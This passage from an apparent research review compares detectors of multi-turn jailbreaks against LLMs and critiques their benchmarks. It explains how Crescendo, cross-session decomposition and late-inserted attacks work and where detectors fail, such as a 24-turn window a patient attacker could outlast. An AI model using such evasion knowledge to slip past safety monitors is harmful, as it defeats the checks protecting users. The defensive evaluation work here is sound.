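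The human-written attacks are the 537 conversations that Li and colleagues' red-teamers produced. The harmless conversations are 2,000 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, sampled to match the attacks in length. The study also tests 149 successful Crescendo attacks by an attacker agent against Llama 3.1 8B, and it repeats the test on the human-written attacks with Qwen2.5-7B supplying the gradients. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

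| User messages read at a time | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All, scored once | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

For the human-written attacks on Llama 3.1, the detector got worse with each increase in the number of messages it read, from one to seven. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 50.8% of the attacks when it scored single messages and 32.0% when it scored the full history. The gap in AUROC was wider in conversations with seven or more user messages (0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for the full history), which is consistent with additional harmless text diluting the signal.

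The full history is scored once, whereas each window size is scored once per message and keeps the highest score, so the last row differs from the others in scoring method as well as context. The rows for one to seven messages all use the same scoring method. On the study's synthetic harmless conversations, three-message windows and the full history did almost equally well, so testing against those alone would have hidden the decline. With three-message windows, a threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

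The Crescendo results are worse. With single messages, the detector did no better than chance, and with more context it ranked the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The study's explanation is that the attacker's questions are neutral and formal, and the harmful content appears in replies that the detector never reads. The Crescendo conversations were also short, averaging about three user messages. Longer harmless conversations had more chances of a high score, which may have lowered the windowed results. This can't be the whole explanation, since the AUROC was also 0.316 when each conversation received only one score.

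With Qwen2.5, the order reversed and the full history gave the best results, though every version was close to chance. The reversal did not hold at a 10% false-positive rate, which a filter might use. At that rate, the classifier caught 14.5% of the attacks when it read single messages and 9.7% when it read the full history, slightly fewer than random flagging would catch.

Llama Guard 3 also received only the user's messages. On Crescendo, its AUROC rose from 0.139 with single messages to 0.194 with all of them, though both figures are far below chance. On the human-written attacks, it scored 0.453 with three-message windows and 0.441 with the full history. Meta built Llama Guard to judge replies as well as prompts, so the test omitted much of what it would normally use.

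The study attributes the decline on Llama 3.1 to dilution by harmless turns and tested three ways to undo it. One subtracted the gradient of the surrounding context, another removed directions typical of harmless conversation, and the third built the reference direction from multi-turn attacks. None did better than the plain three-message window. If harmless turns only added noise, at least subtracting the context gradient should have helped. The subtraction seems to have removed part of the attack signal too, which suggests that harmless and harmful conversations overlap more than the dilution explanation implies.

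### Relevant history, and whether a classifier uses it

If irrelevant text is the problem, a system could select only the relevant earlier messages. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) tests such a defence against attackers who split a harmful goal into separate queries and send them in different sessions. For each new query, a retriever searches a bank of past queries for related ones and passes them to the guard. Recall for harmful queries was higher with five retrieved queries than with one, for every trained retriever and every guard tested.

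The choice of queries mattered as well as their number. The study compared its own retriever with random selection from queries known to serve the same goal. With one or three past queries, the retriever's choices gave every guard higher recall, presumably because some pieces of a plan reveal more than others. A larger guard was not always better, and Qwen3-14B's recall levelled off at about 0.59 with trained retrievers.

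These attacks do not escalate within one conversation. The bank held queries from decomposition attacks, and finding the related pieces among a provider's ordinary traffic would be much harder. Still, the result fits the others fairly well, since the extra text was mostly relevant and it helped.

A classifier can also receive the relevant context and fail to use it. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which deals with harmful chat dialogue rather than jailbreaks, tests this with 60 pairs of constructed dialogues in Chinese and English. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same utterance. The earlier turns show whether the speaker is reporting or opposing a harmful view, or endorsing and recruiting for it.

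A model that reads only the final utterance must give both dialogues in a pair the same verdict, so it can't classify both correctly. With the full dialogue, the models in the test classified both correctly in at most two of the 60 pairs, while random guessing would get about 15. They also flagged between 55% and 72% of the harmless dialogues. The study describes the test as exploratory, and its authors labeled the dialogues without independent review. But the dialogues were designed so that the context determined the correct answer, and the models' verdicts hardly ever changed in the right direction.

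## How much better do purpose-built conversation detectors score?

General-purpose guards often improved little when given more of the conversation. Two security companies, Highflame and Zscaler, built detectors specifically for dialogues, and in the companies' own 2026 tests, both detectors beat every alternative by a wide margin. Highflame's DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, against 60% for Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. Zscaler's hierarchical transformer caught 92.1%, against 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both detectors use the earlier turns, but the companies also trained them on conversations similar to those in the tests, which may account for much of the margin.

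### DeepContext's running memory

A language-model guard that reads the whole dialogue has to process the same text again at every turn. DeepContext processes each message once and keeps a summary of the conversation, which it updates as new messages arrive. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, converts the new message into a vector e_t, giving more weight to the words that matter most for safety. A recurrent network then combines this vector with its memory of the conversation so far, h_{t−1}:

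h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Here h̃_t is a proposed new memory, which the network calculates from the message and the old memory. The gate z_t holds a number between 0 and 1 for each memory entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If an entry is 0.5 in the old memory and 1.0 in the proposal, a gate of 0.2 gives a new value of 0.6. A gate close to 0 keeps the old value almost unchanged, so the memory can in principle retain a suspicious sign from the second turn through ten turns of small talk. During training, the network learns when to keep an entry and when to overwrite it.

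The last stage computes the risk score from both the memory and the vector of the current message. Albrethsen and colleagues passed it the vector directly so that a single blatant message would still trigger an alarm after a harmless opening. DeepContext therefore contains something close to a message-level classifier, plus a memory. They did not test a version without the memory, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

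DeepContext's memory has a fixed size, so the work per turn does not grow with the conversation. On the same hardware, DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 to 125 milliseconds for the three open language-model guards and 4 milliseconds for Llama Prompt Guard 2.

### Results against nine alternatives

The 210 attacks in the DeepContext test come from six collections, 35 from each. Two collections contain attacks by human red-teamers, three contain automated attacks, and one contains both. The 800 harmless conversations come from four other collections, 200 from each, and cover general chat, function calling, instruction following and everyday help.

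The counts below are calculated from the published recall and precision. Those figures have only two decimal places, so each count could be off by a few conversations.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 210 | Harmless conversations flagged, of 800 | F1 | Mean turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 174 | 28 (3.5%) | 0.84 | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 126 | 40 (5.0%) | 0.67 | 5.83 |
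| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 120 | 25 (3.1%) | 0.67 | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 27 (3.4%) | 0.65 | 5.73 |
| DeBERTa prompt-injection detector | 128 | 79 (9.8%) | 0.62 | 5.27 |
| Google Model Armor | 113 | 67 (8.3%) | 0.58 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3Guard | 76 | 14 (1.8%) | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 88 | 47 (5.9%) | 0.51 | 6.09 |
| Amazon Prompt Attack Guardrails | 84 | 149 (18.7%) | 0.38 | 5.61 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 23 | 14 (1.8%) | 0.19 | 8.00 |

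DeepContext caught about 48 more attacks than Llama Prompt Guard 2 and raised about 12 fewer false alarms. Granite Guardian and GPT-5 Nano are better comparisons because their false-positive rates were almost the same as DeepContext's. DeepContext caught 54 more attacks than Granite Guardian and 58 more than GPT-5 Nano. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 210.

Granite Guardian, GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 each read the last five turns, so the gap is not between detectors that see history and detectors that don't. For the other five alternatives, Albrethsen and colleagues don't state how they converted scores for separate turns into a verdict on the whole conversation. They probably used the any-turn rule, since a mean detection turn requires a score at each turn.

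The alternatives also differ in what they detect. Llama Prompt Guard 2 and the DeBERTa detector are small classifiers for the explicit wording of known attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A patient attacker who only asks polite questions uses little of that wording, so these classifiers have little to detect with or without the conversation history.

### A lead without any history

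Albrethsen and colleagues also tested the detectors on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts in which the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. Because each example is a single prompt, DeepContext has no earlier turns to remember.

| Detector | Recall, single prompts | Precision, single prompts | Recall, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
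| GPT-5 Nano | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

DeepContext was also the best detector on single prompts, where its recall was 50 percentage points higher than Llama Prompt Guard 2's, compared with 23 points higher on conversations. At least part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than memory, such as its training data or encoder.

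DeepContext's memory may still help. Granite Guardian detected every harmful single prompt but only 57% of the multi-turn attacks, while DeepContext's recall fell from 100% to 83%. Recall also fell much more for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 than for DeepContext. The smaller drop could mean that DeepContext handles dialogue better, but it could also result from its training set containing more attacks like those in the test.

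Azure's result is a reason not to read the product rankings too literally. Prompt Shield caught nothing on JailbreakBench, where many of the harmful prompts are plain requests without any trick. If the product mainly detects tricks, its low recall on conversations may have less to do with missing context than Albrethsen and colleagues suggest.

### What the detection times show

On average, DeepContext flagged an attack at turn 4.24, and the median attack had seven turns. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the early detection to the model's memory, which lets signs of an attack accumulate before the attacker makes an explicit request. They don't define the average, but it probably leaves out missed attacks, which would explain Qwen3Guard's low average.

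If so, DeepContext's result is fairly good, since it caught more attacks than any alternative and still had a lower average than all of them except Qwen3Guard. A comparison limited to attacks both detectors caught would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

Azure's average of 8.00 is much weaker evidence because it comes from about 23 detected attacks, and the longest attack in the test has 49 turns. If Prompt Shield flagged that attack at its final turn, the average for the other 22 would be about 6.1. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the delay to scoring prompts in isolation, but a few long conversations could produce the same average.

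The averages also don't show how many alarms came in time, because the test doesn't label the turn at which the assistant first gives harmful help. In the paper's Crescendo example, DeepContext doesn't block anything until the fourth user message, after the assistant has already written a vaguer version of what the attacker wants. The conversation continues after the block because the detector was scoring a recording.

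### The hierarchical transformer's two levels

Zscaler's detector also processes turns separately, but it keeps all of them available instead of combining them into one memory. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes the detector's two levels.

At the first level, a multilingual language model with 278 million parameters reads each turn separately, along with a marker for the speaker. It produces one vector that summarises the turn and one for each token. At the second level, a smaller network receives the summary vectors in order, with information about each turn's position and speaker. It compares the turns and can also use the vectors for individual tokens in any of them. The output is a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

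The detector accepts up to 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. Reading the turns separately takes about 1.6 million token comparisons per layer, and the second level adds relatively few, whereas comparing every token with every other would take about 37.7 million. In longer conversations, the detector drops everything before the last 24 turns, so a patient attacker could keep going until it no longer sees the opening.

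In the test, the detector received each conversation without the assistant's final reply, as a filter would if it had to decide before the model answered. Its input still included all the earlier replies, including any harmful ones, so it may have detected some attacks just by recognising an earlier harmful answer.

The Zscaler team also measured how the second level spreads its attention across turns, using 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless conversations. In harmless conversations, about 40% of the weight fell on the first three turns. In jailbreaks, the weight was spread more evenly, with more on later turns. The team interprets this as a sign that the model learned to detect escalation, but a similar shift could appear if the jailbreak conversations were longer.

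### What the Zscaler baselines received

The benchmark contains 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations. The table includes the simpler version of the detector that averages the turn vectors. The F1 scores are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Version that averages the turns | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.83 |
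| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3, whole conversation, one of three analyses positive | 47.1% | 5.8% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3, whole conversation, two of three positive | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |

The detector caught about 800 more jailbreaks than Claude Opus 4.7 and raised roughly half as many false alarms. Because it did better on both measures, the choice of threshold can't explain its lead. The paper reports an F1 of 0.8691 for Opus, but Opus's recall of 78.3% and precision of 90.6% give 0.840. The reported figure matches the average of the F1 scores for jailbreaks and harmless conversations. The gap in F1 for jailbreaks alone is therefore about 0.10, larger than the reported 0.07.

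All of these baselines use several turns of the conversation rather than screening each message alone. "Concatenation" gives Llama 3.3 70B the last four turns. "ToT OR" uses the same model to produce three analyses of the whole conversation, and the result is positive if any one of them is. The paper's discussion treats "ToT OR" as a turn-level classifier, which contradicts the paper's own description of it.

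The rise in recall from 36.2% to 47.1% between these two baselines therefore doesn't show how joined text compares with an any-turn rule. The higher-scoring baseline had a longer input, ran three analyses instead of one and used a more lenient voting rule, and its false-positive rate was higher too. The version that needs two positive analyses is a fairer match for the four-turn version, since they flagged about the same number of harmless conversations. It read the whole conversation but caught only about 47 more of the 5,856 jailbreaks. The two versions' instructions differ, but Llama 3.3 seems to have gained very little from the longer history, much like the guards in Highflame's test.

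The benchmark also includes other kinds of attack, and only about a third of its jailbreaks are clear cases of gradual escalation, based on the paper's descriptions. Another 729 are ordinary conversations with a single adversarial turn inserted late, and 318 are short attempts to override the model's instructions. A good filter that checks one message at a time might catch many of these 1,047 attacks without seeing the rest of the conversation. The paper doesn't report results by type of attack, so recall for gradual escalation could be higher or lower than 92.1%.

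### How much of the lead comes from relating the turns

The most informative comparison in the table is with the version that averages the turns, which has the same turn encoder and training conversations as the full detector but ignores the order of the turns. The gap of 16.5 percentage points in recall can't be attributed to order alone, because averaging also removes attention to particular turns and words. Running the full detector on shuffled conversations would isolate the effect of order, but the paper doesn't include that test. The gap also doesn't measure the value of seeing the conversation history, because both versions read every turn.

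The averaging version also did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7, with slightly lower recall and fewer false alarms. It did far better than Llama 3.3, a general model with about 250 times as many parameters. A simple method that ignores turn order can therefore nearly match a frontier model on this benchmark if it is trained on similar conversations. Most of the detector's lead over Llama 3.3 probably comes from training.

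*SpecGuard* makes it possible to separate these effects more directly. The detector has no trained parameters of its own. It converts each exchange into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal or the assistant has given procedural detail, and checks them against ten fixed rules. Four rules cover forbidden combinations of facts within one exchange. The other six have the form F(H ∧ X G), which means that condition H holds in some exchange and condition G holds in the next.

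Its developers ran the four same-turn rules alone, then all ten rules, on the same extracted facts. They also ran four open guard models on each exchange separately, under the any-turn rule. The guards are a proper baseline without conversation history, though they saw each reply as well as the user's message. Their recall ranged from 5.6% to 62.7%, with false-positive rates of at most 7.6%.

| Test set | Best guard, F1 | Same-turn rules, F1 | All ten rules, F1 | Extra unsafe dialogues caught | Extra false alarms |
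|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 of 1,981 | 1 of 1,621 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 of 2,005 | 14 of 1,634 |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 of 1,680 | 5 of 1,154 |

SpecGuard beat the best guard by 0.22 to 0.29 in F1, but the cross-turn rules account for only 0.006 to 0.062 of that. They raised recall by 1.3, 8.6 and 11.0 percentage points and added very few false alarms. These figures probably understate the value of conversation history, because some of the facts that the same-turn rules use already summarise earlier exchanges.

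### Familiar training data

DeepContext's training and test sets share three collections, which supplied 70 of the 210 test attacks and 200 of the 800 harmless test conversations. Even if DeepContext caught all 70 of those attacks, it must have caught about 104 of the other 140, or 74%. That is still a good result, but the paper doesn't break down any detector's results by source, so DeepContext's lead over other detectors on those 140 attacks is unknown.

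Highflame has named the sources of only 169,657 of the 437,058 training conversations. The rest are proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how closely they resemble the test.

A related problem is that each of the test's ten collections supplied either attacks or harmless conversations, never both. The function-calling dialogues, for instance, were all harmless. A detector can therefore score well partly by recognising what kind of dataset a conversation comes from, and a detector trained on some of the same datasets is most likely to learn this.

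Zscaler's test data overlaps more with its training data. Four public collections of ordinary dialogues supplied 6,665 of the 8,182 harmless test conversations and also appear in the training set. Zscaler generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test jailbreaks, about 55%, and the training set contains several of the same types of attack. The team removed any test conversation that shared its first or last user message, or a longer opening or ending, with a training conversation. These checks catch copies but not different conversations written to the same plan, so the paper's description of the benchmark as out-of-distribution seems generous.

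The Zscaler team also compared five depths of the second level on the test set and reported the best one as its main result. This matters much less, because even the depth with the lowest recall caught 89.8% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%.

Research on single prompts suggests how much familiar data can affect scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy but scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. An earlier version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points. The new prompts are probably harder because their purpose is hidden behind context, but both guards were tested on the same prompts, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain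 why one lost so much more.

*GuardNet* (2026) found an even sharper drop for a prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI, which also made the DeBERTa detector in Highflame's test. Its F1 fell from 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data to 0.000 on JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the task also changed. A detector built to find injected instructions would not normally be expected to flag a plainly worded harmful request.

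### Tests by the developers

Highflame and Zscaler each tested their own detector, choosing the test conversations, the alternatives to compare it with and the settings. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of either detector. Highflame has an online demonstration of DeepContext, but trying it by hand can't replace a large test on new conversations.

A different test can reverse the ranking. Mishra and colleagues also built a recurrent detector, CRA-Net, which tracks how far a conversation drifts from its opening, how much sensitive information it accumulates and whether the assistant refuses less often over time. They trained it on synthetic eight-turn attacks and harmless conversations of the same length and topic. On a held-out part of this data, CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993, but GPT-4o-mini separated the two groups perfectly when given the full transcript.

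They then tested the detectors on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless conversations, each with three user messages. A version of CRA-Net, the purpose-built detector, reached an AUROC of 0.919 (0.929 in another part of the paper). That placed it between two general guards: the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which read the full transcripts and scored 0.997, and a small Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.695. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3Guard is more accurate, but present CRA-Net as an option that takes less compute and can score each turn.

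This is hard to reconcile with Highflame's test, in which a much larger Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of the attacks. The threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC, may explain part of the difference. Highflame used Qwen3Guard's own verdicts, which flagged only about 1.8% of harmless conversations. The guard would probably have caught more attacks with a threshold that allowed as many false alarms as DeepContext raised. The human-written attacks may also have been more explicit than Highflame's.

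Baseline figures in developers' papers can contain errors that an outside test would expose. *SpecGuard* reports that the guard model WildGuard flagged 53.9% of the attacks and 2.2% of the harmless dialogues on SafeMTData. If WildGuard flags dialogues that score above a threshold, every flagged attack scored higher than every harmless dialogue that passed. The AUROC should then be at least 0.539 × 0.978, or 0.527, but the paper reports 0.444. The two results must come from different scores, and a reader who saw only the AUROC would wrongly conclude that WildGuard did worse than chance.

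## How much of the score comes from conversation length and repeated wording?

A detector can score well because of the way the testers built their conversations. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, found that their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 almost entirely because successful attacks were shorter than failed ones. The study has no harmless dialogues, so its figures measure how well a detector predicts whether an attack will succeed, not how well it tells an attack from an ordinary conversation.

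### Conversations as paths

Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo conversations with PyRIT, an open-source attack tool. A small Llama 3.1 model wrote the attacking turns, and gpt-oss-120b judged after each reply whether the attack had succeeded. Each attack had up to eight turns (a turn is a user message and its reply) and could withdraw a refused question at most twice. The recorded conversations leave out the withdrawn exchanges, which a provider would have seen.

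Overall, 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 48% against gpt-oss-120b, 69% against Llama 3.1, 80% against Mistral Small 3.2 and 81% against Qwen 2.5.

The study's detector, PsychoPass, converts every message into a vector, so a conversation of N messages becomes a path v₁, …, v_N. It then measures the shape of the path. The total length, for example, is the sum of the distances between neighbouring messages:

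L = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_{N−1}‖

The straight-line distance between the first and last messages, divided by L, is close to 1 if the conversation moved steadily in one direction and close to 0 if it wandered. Other features describe how individual coordinates rise and fall. Ozmen and Majumdar trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, to predict success from these features. They tried two kinds of vector, one based on weighted word counts and one from an embedding model, which is meant to capture meaning.

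### What the number of turns gave away

Every failed attack used all eight turns, because the attacker stopped only on success or at the limit. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, so the number of turns alone was enough to guess nearly every outcome.

Removing the turn count from the features left the AUROC unchanged at 0.991. A three-turn conversation has six messages, with five steps between them, while an eight-turn conversation has 15 steps. If the steps are about equally long, the second path is three times as long as the first, so the path length L indicates conversation length almost as well as the turn count does. A filter could not use this information during an attack, because nobody knows at the third turn how long the conversation will be.

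To remove the effect, Ozmen and Majumdar cut the conversations to their first six turns and excluded any that ended sooner. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the vectors and the classifier.

The cut also changed the mix of attacks in the test. The percentages imply that about 641 successes and 2,285 failures remained, or about 12% of the original successes and nearly all the original failures. The other successful attacks had finished within five turns. The result therefore applies to unusually slow successes and may not hold for the quicker ones, which were the majority.

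The remaining signal may also have little to do with the attacker's path. PsychoPass uses the target's replies, and the four targets differ in style and in how often attacks on them succeed. If each target received the same number of attacks, which is consistent with the overall success rate, predicting success from the target's identity alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66 on the full set. The published rates don't allow the same calculation for the six-turn set, but 0.66 is close to the 0.65 to 0.70 that Ozmen and Majumdar attribute to geometry. The paper pools all four targets, so it doesn't show whether the signal reflects the attacker's behaviour or the response patterns of particular models. Testing the classifier on one target at a time would separate these explanations.

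The important features also varied across the four combinations of vectors and classifier, and no group of features was reliably important in all four. Long declines in a coordinate and the timing of unusually low values were the most reliable features with word-count vectors, while path length and related measures mattered most with the embedding model.

### The estimate that length carries 95%

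Ozmen and Majumdar also estimate how much of the original separation came from length. They convert each AUROC into a distance d′, the gap between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a d′ of 3.35, and the best six-turn result, 0.700, gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up to the squared total. The share due to length is then

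(3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35² ≈ 95.1%

The calculation assumes that the features follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and that length and shape are independent once the outcome is known. The equal-spread assumption does not hold for the number of turns, since failed attacks all have eight. The two AUROC values also come from different sets of attacks, so some of the drop may come from leaving out attacks that succeeded quickly.

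The 95% is also a share of a squared distance, which exaggerates differences near a perfect score. In AUROC, the six-turn classifier kept 0.20 of the original 0.49 above chance, or about 41%. Length was the main source of the near-perfect result, but the 95% figure is less precise than it looks.

### Predicting success from the opening turns

A signal that appears only at the sixth turn may come too late. Ozmen and Majumdar therefore removed up to four more turns from the end of each six-turn conversation and retrained the classifiers on what was left. They ran Llama Guard 4 on the same shortened conversations for comparison. For PsychoPass, the table reports the logistic regression version with word-count vectors.

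| Turns available | PsychoPass, AUROC | Llama Guard 4, AUROC | Successes PsychoPass flagged | Successes Llama Guard 4 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 | 72.1% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 | 63.6% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 | 60.3% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 | 59.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 | 59.3% | 4.3% |

PsychoPass predicted from the first two turns whether an attack would succeed somewhat better than chance, with a score of 0.609. The test portion should hold about 585 conversations, which gives that score a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way. Of the attacks it flagged, 30.7% went on to succeed, compared with 21.9% of all attacks in the set. It also flagged nearly 40% of the attacks that failed. Its F1 was 0.405, while flagging every attack would give 0.359.

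This signal is a weak basis for blocking anyone. A provider might use it to decide which conversations should get a slower check, but would first need to know how often the detector flags harmless dialogues. The study can't show this because it includes no harmless dialogues.

### Is Llama Guard a fair comparison?

Both groups in this test are attacks, so a perfect attack detector would give every conversation the same high score and have an AUROC of 0.5. Llama Guard 4 scores at chance in the table once two turns are missing, but such a result doesn't show that a guard is unable to recognise gradual escalation early.

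Meta built Llama Guard to find harmful content, while Ozmen and Majumdar trained PsychoPass on the outcomes of attacks by the same attacker against the same targets. Some of the successful attacks ended at the sixth turn, so the full input included their harmful replies. Removing the last turn removed those replies, and Llama Guard's AUROC dropped from 0.575 to 0.522, which is consistent with its purpose. Ozmen and Majumdar acknowledge that content filters detect harm rather than intent, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* interprets Llama Guard 3's poor results on user messages in the same way.

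The scoring may have put Llama Guard at a further disadvantage. At every conversation length, its AUROC is within about 0.004 of the average of the share of successful attacks it flagged and the share of failed attacks it passed. An AUROC computed from yes-or-no verdicts alone would equal that average. PsychoPass's figures don't fit this pattern, so its AUROC probably comes from graded scores. If Llama Guard's verdicts were only yes or no, all the conversations it passed count as ties, and any ranking among them is lost.

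The comparison does support a narrower criticism, that Llama Guard gave little early warning of any attack, successful or not. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 12% of all attacks with six turns available, and about 6% with two. An ordinary text classifier trained on the same outcomes would be a fairer baseline for PsychoPass.

### Escalation from a template

Repeated wording can make a classifier look perfect even when it scores each user message separately. GuardChain (2026), which presents a three-stage jailbreak filter, tested two small classifiers of this kind. Both use the frequencies of words and short phrases. The support vector machine (SVM) adds up a learned weight for each word or phrase, while LightGBM combines many small decision trees.

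The test has 500 conversations of five user messages each. The first four messages follow fixed templates, chosen by category, that move from a general question towards a harmful subject. The fifth is a harmful prompt copied word for word from the test portion of the study's single-prompt data. The test used no chat model, so the conversations don't build on a target's replies as Crescendo attacks do. For the same reason, the study's "attack success rate" is the share of conversations in which the classifier flagged nothing.

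| Classifier | Flagged at any turn | Flagged before the fifth turn | Flagged only at the fifth turn | Median first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 96.0% | 24.8% | 71.2% | Turn 5 |
| LightGBM | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6% | Turn 2 |

The SVM caught 96% of the attacks, close to its 95.5% recall on the single-prompt test that supplied their final messages. It caught 71.2% only at the fifth and final turn, so for most conversations it was repeating that test. If the attacks had stopped one turn earlier, it would have missed those and the 4% it never caught, or 75.2% in total. The paper gives this figure as 71%, which leaves out the 4%.

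LightGBM usually flags a conversation three turns before the harmful request. GuardChain's developers attribute this apparent detection of escalation to phrases in the templates that resemble the training data, and they call the perfect result partly an artefact. Because the templates are fixed, a classifier that recognises a phrase in one of them can catch every conversation built on it. The 500 conversations therefore amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests of early detection.

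The study also tested no harmless conversations. LightGBM wrongly flagged about 2.5% of harmless single prompts, but that rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a student who opened with the same academic question as the template. A classifier can easily reach 100% recall at the second turn if it flags that question no matter who asks it.

### Checking lengths and topics

Unequal lengths can also inflate a score when the test does include harmless dialogues. In Highflame's test of DeepContext, the median attack had seven turns and the median harmless dialogue had four. A classifier that scored each turn at random and used the highest score for the conversation would rank a seven-turn attack above a four-turn harmless dialogue 7 times in 11 on average, because seven of the eleven scores belong to the attack. Its AUROC on conversations of those lengths would be about 0.64.

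A reader can look for results on conversations of equal length, or separate results for short and long ones. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend publishing scores with and without length equalisation and using the gap to measure how much length affects the score. The number of conversations left after equalisation also matters, since equalisation removed 88% of the successes in their own study.

Matching the topics of harmless conversations to those of attacks is harder. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* used a synthetic harmless set of 183 conversations, most of them two turns long, that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The gradient-based detector could score well against this set by detecting an unusual subject. Its AUROC for three-message windows fell from 0.98 to 0.76 when real WildChat conversations replaced the synthetic ones.

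That switch changed length and content together, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. The version that scored the whole history once dropped almost as much, from 0.98 to 0.74, even though longer conversations gave it no extra chances to produce a high score. The change in content therefore probably explains a good part of the decline.

A test of whether a detector recognises escalation needs harmless conversations that are matched to the attacks as well as realistic. The harmless users need to discuss the same subjects as the attackers and ask increasingly specific questions, as a chemistry student might. If they only ask for recipes, a detector that only recognises chemistry vocabulary will do well.

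### Holding out whole sources of attacks

An ordinary test set contains new examples from the same sources as the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of detectors of malicious single prompts. Fomin trained a simple probe on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The probe's AUROC on Llama 3.1 was 0.996 with an ordinary split. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on that dataset. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

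The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of test emails from the Enron collection of business emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when the training data included none. It had apparently learned to recognize Enron emails, which is a useful shortcut because every email in the collection is harmless. Another classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

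Such shortcuts also occur in datasets that contain both harmless and malicious prompts. On five such datasets, the loss in accuracy was 12.5 points. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight in training, and none closed the gap.

The small classifiers that did well on the templates had a much larger drop. GuardChain's developers trained versions of them on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. Recall fell from about 96% on familiar sources to 27.0% for the SVM and 26.0% for LightGBM on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar collections consist largely of plain harmful requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks, so the task changed as well as the source. Still, a high score on one generator's attacks is a poor predictor of performance on another's.

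For gradual escalation, the equivalent check is to leave one attack generator out of training and test on its attacks, for instance training on Crescendo conversations and testing on attacks written by people. PsychoPass has not passed such a test. One model wrote all its attacks with one method, and Ozmen and Majumdar name transfer to other methods as the next step.

### Removing the final request

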